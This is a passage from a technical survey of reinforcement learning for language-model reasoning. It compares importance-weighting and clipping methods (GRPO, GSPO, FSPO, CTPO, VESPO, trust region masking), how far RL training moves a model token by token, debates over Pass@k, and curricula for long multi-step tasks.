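L_tok corrects the probability of each token, but the prefixes still come from μ, and so do the continuations that determine how good a token appears. Both errors are small if π stays close to μ. L_seq avoids both because its only state is the prompt, which doesn't depend on the policy, but it has the exponential variance of W. The post's author initially found the whole-response view more convincing but came to prefer the token view for its stability.

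*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) derives L_tok as a first-order approximation to L_seq. If each token ratio is written as 1 + δₜ, multiplying out the product and dropping every term that contains two or more of the δₜ gives W ≈ 1 + ∑ₜ δₜ. The gradients of the two objectives agree exactly when π equals μ.

The dropped terms are negligible if the *sum* of the δₜ is small, which is a much stricter condition than each δₜ being small. With s = 0.02, the standard deviation of the sum is 0.1 for 25 tokens but 2 for 10,000. At 10,000 tokens, the approximate weight would be negative for about 31 per cent of responses, although W is always positive. L_tok can therefore be a poor approximation for long responses even when every token's probability is within a few per cent of its probability under μ.

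Mao and colleagues argue for the whole-response view when the reward depends on the outcome. They consider two responses with the same opening, one correct and one wrong. The *advantage*, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average for the prompt, is +0.5 for the correct response and −0.5 for the wrong one. μ writes both equally often, but π prefers the correct one, so the next update should make the shared opening more likely. Token weights can't do this, because the opening tokens have the same ratios in both responses and the two advantages cancel. If π completes the opening correctly 60 per cent of the time, the whole-response weights are 1.2 and 0.8 (apart from a common factor for the opening), and the average weighted advantage is 0.1, the correct value for π.

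The example shows that L_tok evaluates an opening by how μ would finish it, an error the blog post also identifies. The two sides therefore agree about what L_tok leaves out, but disagree about whether its bias does more harm than the variance of W.

### Weights for tokens, prefixes and responses

Most methods in use fall between the two objectives. The table compares their weights under the normal model with s = 0.02 and H = 10,000. FSPO comes from Mao and colleagues, CTPO from Zhang and colleagues, and VESPO from Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026). The table gives variances before any clipping, which limits or removes the contribution of extreme weights.

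| Method | Weight | Objective | Main bias | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact correction | W | L_seq | None | 54 |
| PPO, GRPO | ρₜ | L_tok, clipped | Prefixes and continuations from μ | 0.0004 |
| GSPO | W^(1/H) | A length-normalised stand-in for L_seq | Hardly corrects for π at all | 4 × 10^−8 |
| FSPO | W | L_seq, clipped at exp(±c√H) | Loses responses with extreme weights | 54 |
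| CTPO | ρ₁ · … · ρₜ | L_tok with corrected prefixes, clipped | Continuations from μ | 12 on average over positions |
| VESPO | W^a · exp(b(1 − W)) | L_seq with a smooth function of W | Nearly ignores responses with extreme weights | Below 0.4 |

#### Token weights

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) both use token ratios and clip them. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt, all divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

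PPO's clipping doesn't limit a large ratio when the advantage is negative. If a change of subnetwork raises the ratio of a token in a wrong response to 900, PPO multiplies that token's gradient by 900. Li and colleagues identify such updates as a cause of training collapse.

Because the method never multiplies ratios, the variance of its gradient need not grow exponentially. *COPC* (2026) splits the variance of a response's gradient into the variances of the individual token contributions and the covariances between them, without assuming that the contributions are independent. The total is therefore at most H² times the largest variance of a single contribution. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) modifies token weights further, using a rejection test at each position to decide whether the token gets weight 1 or keeps its ratio.

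#### Length normalisation

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, W^(1/H), and clips it once for the whole response. *HISPO* (2026) writes out the gradient, in which every token's term is multiplied by this same factor, whereas GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token.

Taking the root removes nearly all of the correction. Suppose the average log-ratio is 0.001 per token. The exact weight is then about 2.7 for a response of 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for one of 10,000, but the GSPO weight is 1.001 for both. GSPO is therefore almost equivalent to leaving responses unweighted and discarding those that have drifted too far.

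*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this interpretation with an experiment that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems using two versions of GSPO, one of which kept the clipping but removed the weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped. The Qwen team, which developed GSPO and used it to train the Qwen3 models, reports that GSPO clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learns more efficiently. The team considers this evidence that token-level gradients are noisy. Both findings suggest that which responses are discarded matters more than the value of the weight.

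#### A clipping band that widens with length

The spread of log W grows like √H, so a fixed limit on W clips long responses more often than short ones. GSPO instead puts a fixed limit on W^(1/H), which allows log W to grow in proportion to H, so it rarely clips long responses. FSPO keeps the exact weight and clips log W at ±c√H. With c = 0.03, W can reach about 20 for a 10,000-token response.

Mao and colleagues measure how unevenly each method accepts responses of different lengths by taking half the average relative deviation from the overall acceptance rate. This was 0.264 for GSPO, 0.162 for RLOO, which uses whole-response weights with a fixed limit, and 0.037 for FSPO. With RLOO, responses eventually became extremely long and contained a lot of filler. Mao and colleagues suggest that the fixed limit removed many of the penalties for long wrong answers.

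Bias can still differ between lengths when acceptance rates are equal. With s = c = 0.03, the band includes about 68 per cent of the responses that μ generates, at any length. Under the normal model, it includes about 63 per cent of the responses that π would generate at 1,000 tokens, but only about 15 per cent at 18,000. The theorem by Mao and colleagues, which relates fair acceptance to the direction of the update, assumes that clipping doesn't distort the gradient much within a given length, which becomes harder to satisfy as responses get longer.

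#### Cumulative prefix weights

CTPO multiplies the ratios only up to the current token. The ratios of later tokens average to 1 given the prefix, so including them would add variance without correcting anything about the current token. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is unbiased if each token's advantage depends only on the prefix and that token.

In the normal model, the weight at position t has variance exp(s²t) − 1. At s = 0.02, the variance averaged over all positions is about 12 for a 10,000-token response, compared with the full variance of 54 at the last token. For 32,000 tokens, the average is about 28,000, compared with 360,000 at the last token. The average still grows exponentially with length, and the last token still has the full variance, so CTPO also needs clipping, with limits on the logarithm of the weight that widen in proportion to √t.

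The experiments don't meet the condition for the proof, because they give every token the advantage of the finished response, as GRPO does. The weight then corrects the distribution of prefixes, but the advantages still depend on continuations sampled from μ, as in the example with the shared opening. Differentiating the objective as written also gives a different gradient from the one in the proof, because each prefix weight depends on all tokens up to t and early tokens are therefore counted many times. With ratios near 1, the first token would count H times as much as the last unless the code prevents this.

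#### Reshaping the whole weight

VESPO replaces W with W^a · exp(b(1 − W)), using a = 2 and b = 3 for positive advantages and a = 3 and b = 2 for negative ones. Shen and colleagues derive this form by looking for a distribution between μ and π under which the average of W stays below a limit. The function equals 1 at W = 1, approaches zero when W is very small or very large, and never exceeds 1.21 for positive advantages or 1.24 for negative ones. Its variance is therefore bounded at any response length, without taking a root of W or setting a hard limit on it.

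The bias arises because responses with weights far from 1 hardly contribute. At s = 0.02, the median weight for 10,000 tokens is 0.14, which VESPO changes to 0.25 when the advantage is positive. For 32,000 tokens, the median weight is 0.002, which becomes about 0.00006. A response with an exact weight of 10 should count ten times as much as one with a weight of 1, but it has almost no effect. If the mismatch per token stays the same, training with VESPO relies on a smaller share of the batch as responses get longer.

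### What the training experiments found

The next table gives average scores, in per cent, on competition mathematics and similar benchmarks. The benchmarks and training settings differ between rows, so only scores within a row are comparable. FSPO's scores are from the last checkpoint, and VESPO's are for batches split into eight mini-batches.

| Method | Model | Longest response (tokens) | New method | GSPO | GRPO |
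|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 18,000 | 29.2 | 28.2 | 26.4 |
| FSPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 18,000 | 49.0 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| CTPO | Qwen3-4B | 8,000 | 51.4 | 47.7 | 43.2 |
| CTPO | Qwen3-14B | 8,000 | 58.8 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| VESPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | Not in the main text | 60.9 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| VESPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Not in the main text | 70.0 | 59.1 | 57.0 |

FSPO beats both GSPO and GRPO in every row, but some of the margins are small. Mao and colleagues list a single random seed, and RLOO's best checkpoint on the smaller model outscored FSPO's, 29.4 to 29.2. Allowing RLOO weights of up to 20 didn't improve it, which suggests that FSPO's advantage comes from adapting the limit to length and not just from a higher limit.

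In the CTPO experiments, models could run Python code in up to five rounds. With a fixed clipping range, CTPO scored 55.7 on the 14B model, nearly the same as GSPO. Almost all of CTPO's gain over GSPO therefore comes from its adaptive range, which widens for later tokens. Most of that gain comes from a 9.5-point improvement on AIME 2025, one of the four benchmarks. The fixed range clipped almost no early tokens and up to 20 per cent of late ones, while the adaptive range clipped about 5 to 10 per cent at every position.

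VESPO's lead is largest on a mixture-of-experts model. Shen and colleagues also tested batches split into 64 mini-batches, where VESPO scored 61.8, GRPO 48.6 and GSPO 47.6. Some other methods came closer to VESPO than GSPO did. On the mixture-of-experts model with eight mini-batches, BAPO, which adjusts its clipping limits during training, scored 63.6, and on the 8B model SAPO, a smooth token-level method, tied with VESPO. Shen and colleagues ran the other methods with their official settings and chose each method's checkpoint by its benchmark average, so better tuning might reduce the differences.

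A separate test of training-inference mismatch compared VESPO with GRPO on the same mixture-of-experts model. GRPO's training reward levelled off at about 0.60, but improved with routing replay, which makes the training software use the same subnetworks the sampler chose. VESPO without routing replay did about as well as GRPO with it, and VESPO with routing replay did best. Correcting the cause of a mismatch therefore still helps when the importance weights already limit its effects.

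When Shen and colleagues also divided log W by H before applying VESPO's function, training collapsed at around step 350. Dividing by √H caused periodic spikes in the gradient, while the version without normalisation remained stable. They argue that normalisation lets long responses dominate the gradient. It also brings nearly every weight close to 1, where VESPO's function suppresses almost nothing. GSPO normalises too, but it uses a hard limit to remove responses that drift.

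### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues keep the token objective and study how large its error can be. PPO builds on older *trust region* methods, which guarantee an improvement in the true reward if the predicted improvement exceeds a bound on the error. Let D be the maximum, over all prefixes, of KL(μ‖π), the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of μ and π.

The error is a sum over positions. The term for position t is at most 4 times the product of two total variation distances, one between the two policies' next-token distributions and the other between their prefix distributions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, so the next-token distance is at most √(D/2).

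The classical argument bounds the prefix distance by adding √(D/2) for each of the t − 1 earlier tokens. The contribution at position t then grows linearly with t, and the sum over all positions is at most H(H − 1) · D. For 4,096 tokens and D = 0.0001, the bound is 1,677, although the reward lies between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues obtain a smaller bound by adding the KL divergences of the earlier tokens first and applying Pinsker's inequality only once. The prefix distance is then at most √((t − 1)D/2), which grows like √t, and for D up to 2/H the sum is at most

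(4/3) · H^(3/2) · D,

or about 35 in the example. Another bound uses the KL divergence of whole responses, D_seq, to limit the prefix distance at every position. This gives 2H · √(D · D_seq), or 8.2 if D_seq is 0.01. The bound is linear in H only if D_seq stays fixed as responses get longer. If every token contributes D, then D_seq is HD and the bound again grows like H^(3/2). A further version replaces the worst next-token distance with its average at each position, which helps when only a few positions have large differences.

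Even 8.2 is too large to be useful for a reward between 0 and 1. With D_seq = 0.01, Pinsker's inequality shows that the average rewards of the two policies differ by at most 0.07. Li and colleagues call their guarantee "non-vacuous", but in the abstract of the ICML version they claim only that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds".

The method that follows from this analysis discards whole responses:

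1. Store the sampler's full next-token distributions while generating each response.
2. Compute the KL divergence between these distributions and those of π at every token.
3. If the largest value exceeds a threshold δ, leave the response out of the gradient.
4. Divide the sum of the remaining gradients by the original number of responses, so that discarding many of them makes the update smaller.

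Removing the whole response can't restore the guarantee, because the two policies still differ at the offending prefix. Li and colleagues make this argument against removing only the offending token, but it applies equally to both. The guarantee requires D to be at most δ at every prefix the policies can reach, and each discarded response contains a prefix where D exceeds δ. A single rejection therefore shows that the condition fails, even when the acceptance rate is above the 70 per cent that they suggest gives reasonable confidence in it. Masking can still protect the gradient from extreme ratios, but the guarantee doesn't cover the runs in which masking has any effect.

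The experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, with vLLM as the sampler and PyTorch FSDP for training. The experiments section doesn't state the response length. With PPO clipping, the AIME 2025 score fell rapidly and the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities grew sharply. With masking at δ = 0.05, training remained stable and the score kept improving. This threshold is 500 times the D in the numerical example. At this threshold, the H^(3/2) bound for 4,096 tokens is about 2,600, with distances capped at 1. The theory therefore doesn't explain the improvement in stability, which is an empirical result.

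A limit of 0.001 on the average token divergence also kept training stable. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked in combination. The limit on the maximum catches isolated jumps, such as a change of subnetwork, and the limit on the average catches small differences that accumulate.

Long responses are more likely to contain at least one token above the threshold. If each token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding it, masking removes about 10 per cent of responses with 10,000 tokens and 27 per cent of those with 32,000. Li and colleagues therefore propose a length-neutral variant that replaces the maximum with a normalised score that accounts for each token's position.

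## How far reinforcement learning moves a reasoning model, token by token

The importance weights in the previous section compare a model with a copy of itself from a few updates earlier. Over a full training run, a model can move much further from its starting point. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this distance at every position of long mathematical solutions. The base and trained models made almost the same predictions at most positions, and most of the gain in accuracy came from the few positions where they differed.

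All models in this section learned from *verifiable rewards*, the outcome rewards that a program computes.

### Where the predictions change

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, and two trained versions of it. The SimpleRL version used GRPO, and the other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and a higher upper clipping limit, which allows larger changes. Each trained model wrote 32 solutions to every AIME 2024 problem. Meng and colleagues computed the next-token distributions of the trained model π and the base model π₀ at each prefix of these solutions.

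They compared the two with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. If m is the average of the two distributions, then

JS = ½ · KL(π ‖ m) + ½ · KL(π₀ ‖ m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. KL divergence could be infinite here, because Meng and colleagues first reduced each distribution to the tokens their sampler could pick. These were the most probable tokens that together made up 70 per cent of the probability.

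The divergence was close to zero at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent for DAPO. It misses some changes because it compares reduced distributions. If the base model gives a token probability 0.75 and the trained model gives it 0.99, both samplers always pick that token, so the divergence is zero even though the token-level ratio is 1.32. However, estimates of the full distributions showed a similar pattern.

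Average divergence was highest at the start of a solution, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Isolated large values occurred throughout. At most positions where little changed, the base model was already confident about the next token, often a digit or an operator. Such tokens also add little to the inherent variance that matters in pre-training. SimpleRL mainly changed uncertain predictions, but DAPO also overturned some confident ones.

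Even at positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80 per cent of cases for DAPO and over 90 per cent for SimpleRL. Under DAPO, about 5 per cent of these tokens had a base probability below 0.01. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on 42,000 stored reasoning examples changed many more positions, so fine-tuning does not always produce sparse changes. Reinforcement learning probably changes fewer positions partly because it trains on responses generated by the model itself.

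### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the rare differences matter, Meng and colleagues have the two models write solutions together, a method they call *cross-sampling*. In the forward direction, the base model writes the solution, but the trained model picks the token wherever the JS divergence exceeds a threshold, and the base model continues from that token. In the reverse direction, the models swap roles. By limiting the number of these interventions, the researchers measure how accuracy changes as they accumulate.

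The table gives the results for solutions of up to 8,000 tokens. It counts only interventions that changed the token.

| Test | Training | Direction | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
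| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy rose or fell gradually as the number of interventions grew, so no single token was decisive. In the reverse direction, most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable and often meant the same thing to a human reader, but together they erased the entire gain from training.

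The small numbers in the table don't reflect all of the trained model's contribution. The procedure has to run both models at every token to find the positions where they disagree. A base model working alone would have to make similar choices at the right positions by chance.

A later training experiment gives weaker support for the importance of these tokens. When Meng and colleagues gave high-divergence tokens more weight during DAPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 42.5 to 45.1 per cent. But giving low-divergence tokens more weight instead raised it to 44.9 per cent, so the gain doesn't show that high-divergence tokens were the right ones to target.

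The Qwen Pilot Team, which also produced the cross-sampling study, used a different rule for choosing which tokens to replace in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026). The base model proposes each token, and the trained model replaces it if training has lowered that token's log-probability by more than a set amount. On AIME 2024, with solutions of up to 20,000 tokens, replacing 8.8 per cent of tokens gave 52.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 52.6 per cent for the DAPO model alone. For two other trained models, with 32 and 14 billion parameters, matching or nearly matching the trained model's accuracy required replacing 10.8 and 5.4 per cent of tokens, respectively.

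### What sparsity does to the product

Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 tokens have a ratio of 1.5 and all others have a ratio of 1. The sequence-level ratio is then 1.5^200, or about 10^35. If every token had a ratio of 1.5, it would be about 10^1,761. Sparsity divides the exponent by 50, but the result is still far too large for a useful sample-size bound. If the share of changed tokens stays fixed as responses get longer, the sequence-level ratio still grows exponentially, though more slowly. Removing that exponential dependence would require the number of changed tokens to stay fixed.

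The figure of 10^35 is also a maximum. Suppose the base model splits evenly between two tokens at each of the 200 positions, and the trained model gives one of them probability 0.75. The favoured token has a ratio of 1.5 and the other 0.5, so a solution reaches 10^35 only if it takes the favoured token at all 200 positions. The KL divergence is 0.13 per position and 26 in total, so a typical solution from the trained model has a ratio of about 10^11. The JS divergence is 0.034 per position, slightly above the threshold of 0.03 that Meng and colleagues used for SimpleRL on AIME 2024.

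The cross-sampling results let us replace these invented numbers with a lower bound based on measurements. In the forward direction, the combined sampler differs from the base model only where the trained model picks the token. At each of those positions, the JS divergence exceeds the threshold, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is always at least twice the JS divergence. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the combined sampler and the base model is therefore at least twice the threshold times the average number of interventions.

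That number has to include interventions where both models produced the same token, which the longer version of *Sparse but Critical* also reports. For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the number is 75, so the KL divergence is at least 75 · 0.06 = 4.5. For DAPO, the number is 410 and the threshold is 0.08, which gives at least 66. The DAPO figures for AIME 2025 give at least 65.

The exponentials of these bounds are about 90 for SimpleRL and 10^28 for DAPO. The bounds apply to the combined samplers, which are about as accurate as the trained models, and to the reduced distributions that the samplers used. The true divergences may be much larger, or infinite if the trained model samples tokens that the reduced base distribution excludes. Small differences at the other positions would add to the divergences.

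### Counting answers instead of traces

The DAPO model's accuracy on AIME 2024 is only 5.4 times that of the base model, although a typical solution from the combined sampler is at least about 10^28 times less likely under the base model. Both can be true because many traces lead to the same answer. If there are 10^40 correct traces and the base model gives each a probability of 10^−41, it answers correctly one time in ten.

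*Answer-level coverage* measures this total instead of the probability of any one trace. For a prompt x, let

p(x) = the sum of π₀(y | x) over all responses y with a correct final answer.

The corresponding coverage profile, as Chen and colleagues define it, is the share of prompts with p(x) ≤ 1/N when the comparison policy is the base model restricted to its correct responses. The density ratio of this restricted policy relative to the base model is the 1/p from the first section. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) treats the same policy as the ideal distribution to learn from.

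The gain in accuracy requires very little divergence in principle. To raise the success rate on one problem from p to q, a policy can multiply the probability of every correct trace by q/p and that of every wrong trace by (1 − q)/(1 − p). This changes the distribution by a KL divergence of

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and no policy with success rate q can have a smaller one. For p = 8.2 per cent and q = 44.8 per cent, it is about 0.48, whereas the bound for DAPO was 66. (The comparison is rough, because success rates vary between problems.)

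Some of the excess probably comes from choices that don't affect the answer. Suppose a solution contains 200 places where two wordings are equally good. If the base model picks each wording half the time and the trained model always picks the same one, the sequence-level ratio is 2^200 but the success rate is unchanged. But the reverse swaps show that at least some of the changed tokens affect the answer, even when they look interchangeable.

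In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced the base model Olmo-3-7B to begin each response with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", which takes only two tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. The best opening for Qwen3-14B, "Alright" followed by a comma, raised accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent. Responses could be up to 31,744 tokens long.

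Reinforcement learning raised the probability of these openings from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo, a ratio of about 5, and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen, a ratio of about 15. The KL divergence between the base and trained models peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. When the base Olmo model continued from an opening written by the trained model, it reached the trained model's accuracy. In Olmo's training data, "Okay" opened 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces, so the word works as a cue for a style of reasoning the model had already learned. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by replacing "okay" with "chicken" in the data and retraining, after which "Chicken" also worked as a cue.

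#### When answer-level coverage applies

Answer-level coverage is the right measure if the reward depends only on the final answer and the learner samples its own traces. Best-of-N then needs about 1/p(x) draws, whatever the probability of each trace. Answer-level coverage is not enough if the learner has to imitate a particular trace or use exact importance weights to reuse another model's responses, since both depend on the probabilities of individual traces. It also doesn't help in the full-string problem, where only one response is correct.

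A correct answer can also come from a wrong argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics problems whose reasoning a program can check. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5 per cent for problems with 15 operations to 31.6 per cent for those with 23. Doubling the training steps did not change this. p(x) should therefore count only valid traces for proofs and any other use in which people rely on the argument.

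Guessing is another problem when the number of draws is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would have about a 23 per cent chance of getting the correct answer at least once in 256 draws.

### Does training reach beyond the base model?

Yue and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argue that training often improves a model's success with a few sampled responses but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve with many. They also examined how likely the trained model's responses were under the base model, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that they concluded current training often remains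 bounded by the base model.

The measure is Pass@k, which for a single problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one draw is correct. If training raises p from 0.05 to 0.5, Pass@1 grows tenfold, but Pass@256 barely changes because it was already almost 1. If training lowers p from 0.01 to 0.0001 on another problem, Pass@1 barely changes, but Pass@256 falls from 92 to 2.5 per cent. A model's average Pass@1 can therefore rise even as it solves fewer problems in 256 draws.

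*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) recommends reporting the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ, for several values of τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of this share over all τ. For k = 256, about 63 per cent of the weight falls on values of τ below 1/256, so the metric depends more on occasional successes than on reliability.

#### Evidence that training concentrates existing ability

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that success rates tended to rise on problems the base model already solved often, and fell on those it rarely solved. During training, the model increasingly wrote responses with low *perplexity* under the base model, meaning that the base model gave their tokens fairly high probabilities on average. The two models can still give the same response very different probabilities. If the perplexity of a 1,000-token response is 1.2 under the base model and 1.1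 under the trained one, the sequence-level ratio is about 10^38.

A test on a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gives more direct evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) selected 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always picked the most probable token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random draws, and a single draw succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time. Since the base model could already solve these problems, the result is little evidence about harder ones. In a longer run of 2,000 further steps, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent even under lenient scoring, which the paper describes as a modest gain in reasoning beyond better formatting.

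Results from November 2026 show the same pattern for longer responses. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), a model with thinking mode on and a limit of 8,192 tokens improved from 53.5 to 64.6 per cent on Pass@1, but only from 90.4 to 90.8 per cent on Pass@256. Just turning on the base model's thinking mode had raised Pass@1 by 35.5 points, and a model trained with thinking off ended within two points of that result. As with the two-token openings, much of the training gain came from getting the model to use a way of reasoning it already had.

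But when another language model also judged the reasoning, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 192 draws rose from 46 to 56 per cent. With only 50 problems, the uncertainty interval for this gain runs from 0 to 20 points. Pass@256 could fail to capture an improvement in the quality of the reasoning, though the evidence for this is weak.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined a model's internal representations and concluded that training changed the output distribution but not how the model represents arithmetic errors. The finding covers only arithmetic errors, and a change in the output distribution alone can still make a rare solution common.

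#### Evidence for new abilities

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the strongest reply, attributing the fall in Pass@256 to continued training on problems that the model can already solve, which can hide progress on others. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 draws became solvable during training. Selection can explain part of this result. If the base model has a 0.002 probability of solving a problem on each draw, all 256 draws fail about 60 per cent of the time, and another 256 draws from the same model would then include at least one success with a probability of about 40 per cent.

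Another experiment in the paper avoids this issue. Training only on the problems with the lowest initial success raised Pass@256 on whole benchmarks above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. This suggests that the narrowing Yue and colleagues describe depends on the choice of training problems and is not inherent in reinforcement learning.

Training length may also matter. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the ProRL project (2025) argued that earlier experiments covered too few domains and stopped before real exploration could begin. Its longer runs reportedly solved some problems that the base model had failed to solve even with extensive sampling. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how severe the limit is depends on the base model, the task and the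 length of training, and that many apparent contradictions reflect how well the base model already suits the task.

In theory, the limit is that training on a model's own samples can't produce a response that initially had probability zero. But a language model gives every possible response a positive probability unless the sampler removes unlikely tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* tested this removal when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy fell substantially even when the excluded tokens together held only 5 per cent of the probability at each step. Rare tokens are therefore useful for learning, although the trained model seldom makes a token its first choice if that token was very unlikely before training.

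*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small sub-tasks it can already solve, and that this could let it combine them into long solutions that the base model almost never produces. Suppose a problem has 30 steps and the base model gets each right with probability 0.5. It solves the problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the probability per step to 0.9, the model solves the 30-step problem 4 per cent of the time.

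The token-level ratios in this example are modest, but the success rate rises by a factor of about 45 million. The base model barrier does not rule out such a gain, because its proof uses hard prompts that share nothing with easier ones. Whether the 30-step solution counts as a new ability or a more reliable version of an old one depends on how many draws the base model gets. It would almost certainly fail in 256 draws but succeed almost certainly in ten billion.

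## Training agents on trajectories of many steps

An *agent* is a language model that writes a command, reads what the environment returns, such as a web page or a program's output, and repeats this until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. If every step must go right, the probability of success is a product over steps, as in the 30-step problem in the previous section. An agent trained only on final outcomes may then have no successful attempts at a long task to learn from. One remedy is to train on short tasks first.

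### From short chains to long ones

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) analyse this remedy in *H1* using chains of maths problems, which have many dependent steps but no environment. They link GSM8K problems so that each answer becomes a number in the next problem. For example, one problem asks what Weng earned from babysitting, and the next is about a wallet that costs ten times that amount. The model receives a reward only if its last answer is correct.

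Let qⱼ be the probability of getting step j right after getting all earlier steps right. A chain of H steps then succeeds with probability

P_H = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_H, with qⱼ = p · σⱼ.

Here p is the model's reliability on a single problem, and σⱼ covers whatever else step j of a long chain requires, such as keeping track of earlier results. The factor σⱼ matters in practice. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8 per cent of single problems, so it would have solved 68.5 per cent of pairs if its errors were independent, but it solved only 35.1 per cent.

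The proof uses the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient, which is the squared length of the expected gradient divided by the variance of its estimate. With N attempts on full chains, this ratio is proportional to N · P_H, because only successful attempts carry much information. The ratio must be at least 1 to secure half of the improvement that a noiseless gradient would guarantee, so N must be of order 1/P_H. For 20 steps with qⱼ = 0.5, that is about a million attempts per update. The noiseless improvement also shrinks, roughly in proportion to P_H², because improving at one step hardly changes the chance of finishing the chain.

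The curriculum starts with chains of length one and moves from length k to k + 1 once q_k is at least 1 − ε. The developer chooses ε so that (1 − ε)^H is at least c, the target success rate at full length. For c = 0.5 and H = 20, ε is about 0.034. At every stage, the model reaches the new step with probability at least c, so attempts are informative from the start. Training is noisiest just before the move to k + 1, when only a share ε of attempts fail at the new step. Each update then needs about 1/ε attempts to include such failures, or about 29 in the example. Since ε is roughly −log(c)/H, the batch grows linearly with H instead of exponentially. Motwani and colleagues find the same scaling for a learner that trains on full chains with a reward after every correct step.

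In the hidden-string example, the learner in such a curriculum would practice writing the first token, then the first two, and so on. This would take about 200 attempts for H = 100, the same as retrying with a verdict on every prefix, because both methods score the first k tokens for every k. But the learner wouldn't need resets, since it can already write the correct prefix by itself.

#### What the theorem assumes

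Every qⱼ must start between δ and 1 − δ for some fixed δ, so the model needs a reasonable chance of getting each new step right once the earlier ones are right. This is a coverage condition for single steps, similar to the one that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu place on single tokens. If one step requires an idea that the model produces once in a billion attempts, the curriculum stalls at that step.

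The proof also gives each depth its own parameters, apart from a shared block that determines p, and assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps. The gradient of q_k must vanish no faster than polynomially as q_k approaches 1, or the number of updates could still be enormous. The developer also needs checkable short tasks that lead up to the long one. Artificial chains provide these automatically, but a large software project may not divide neatly into such tasks.

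#### What the experiments found

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 200 steps at each chain length from one to five. They compared this curriculum with three baselines that used the same amount of computation. The table shows percentage accuracy by chain length.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Only length 1 | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
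| Only length 5 | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| All five lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

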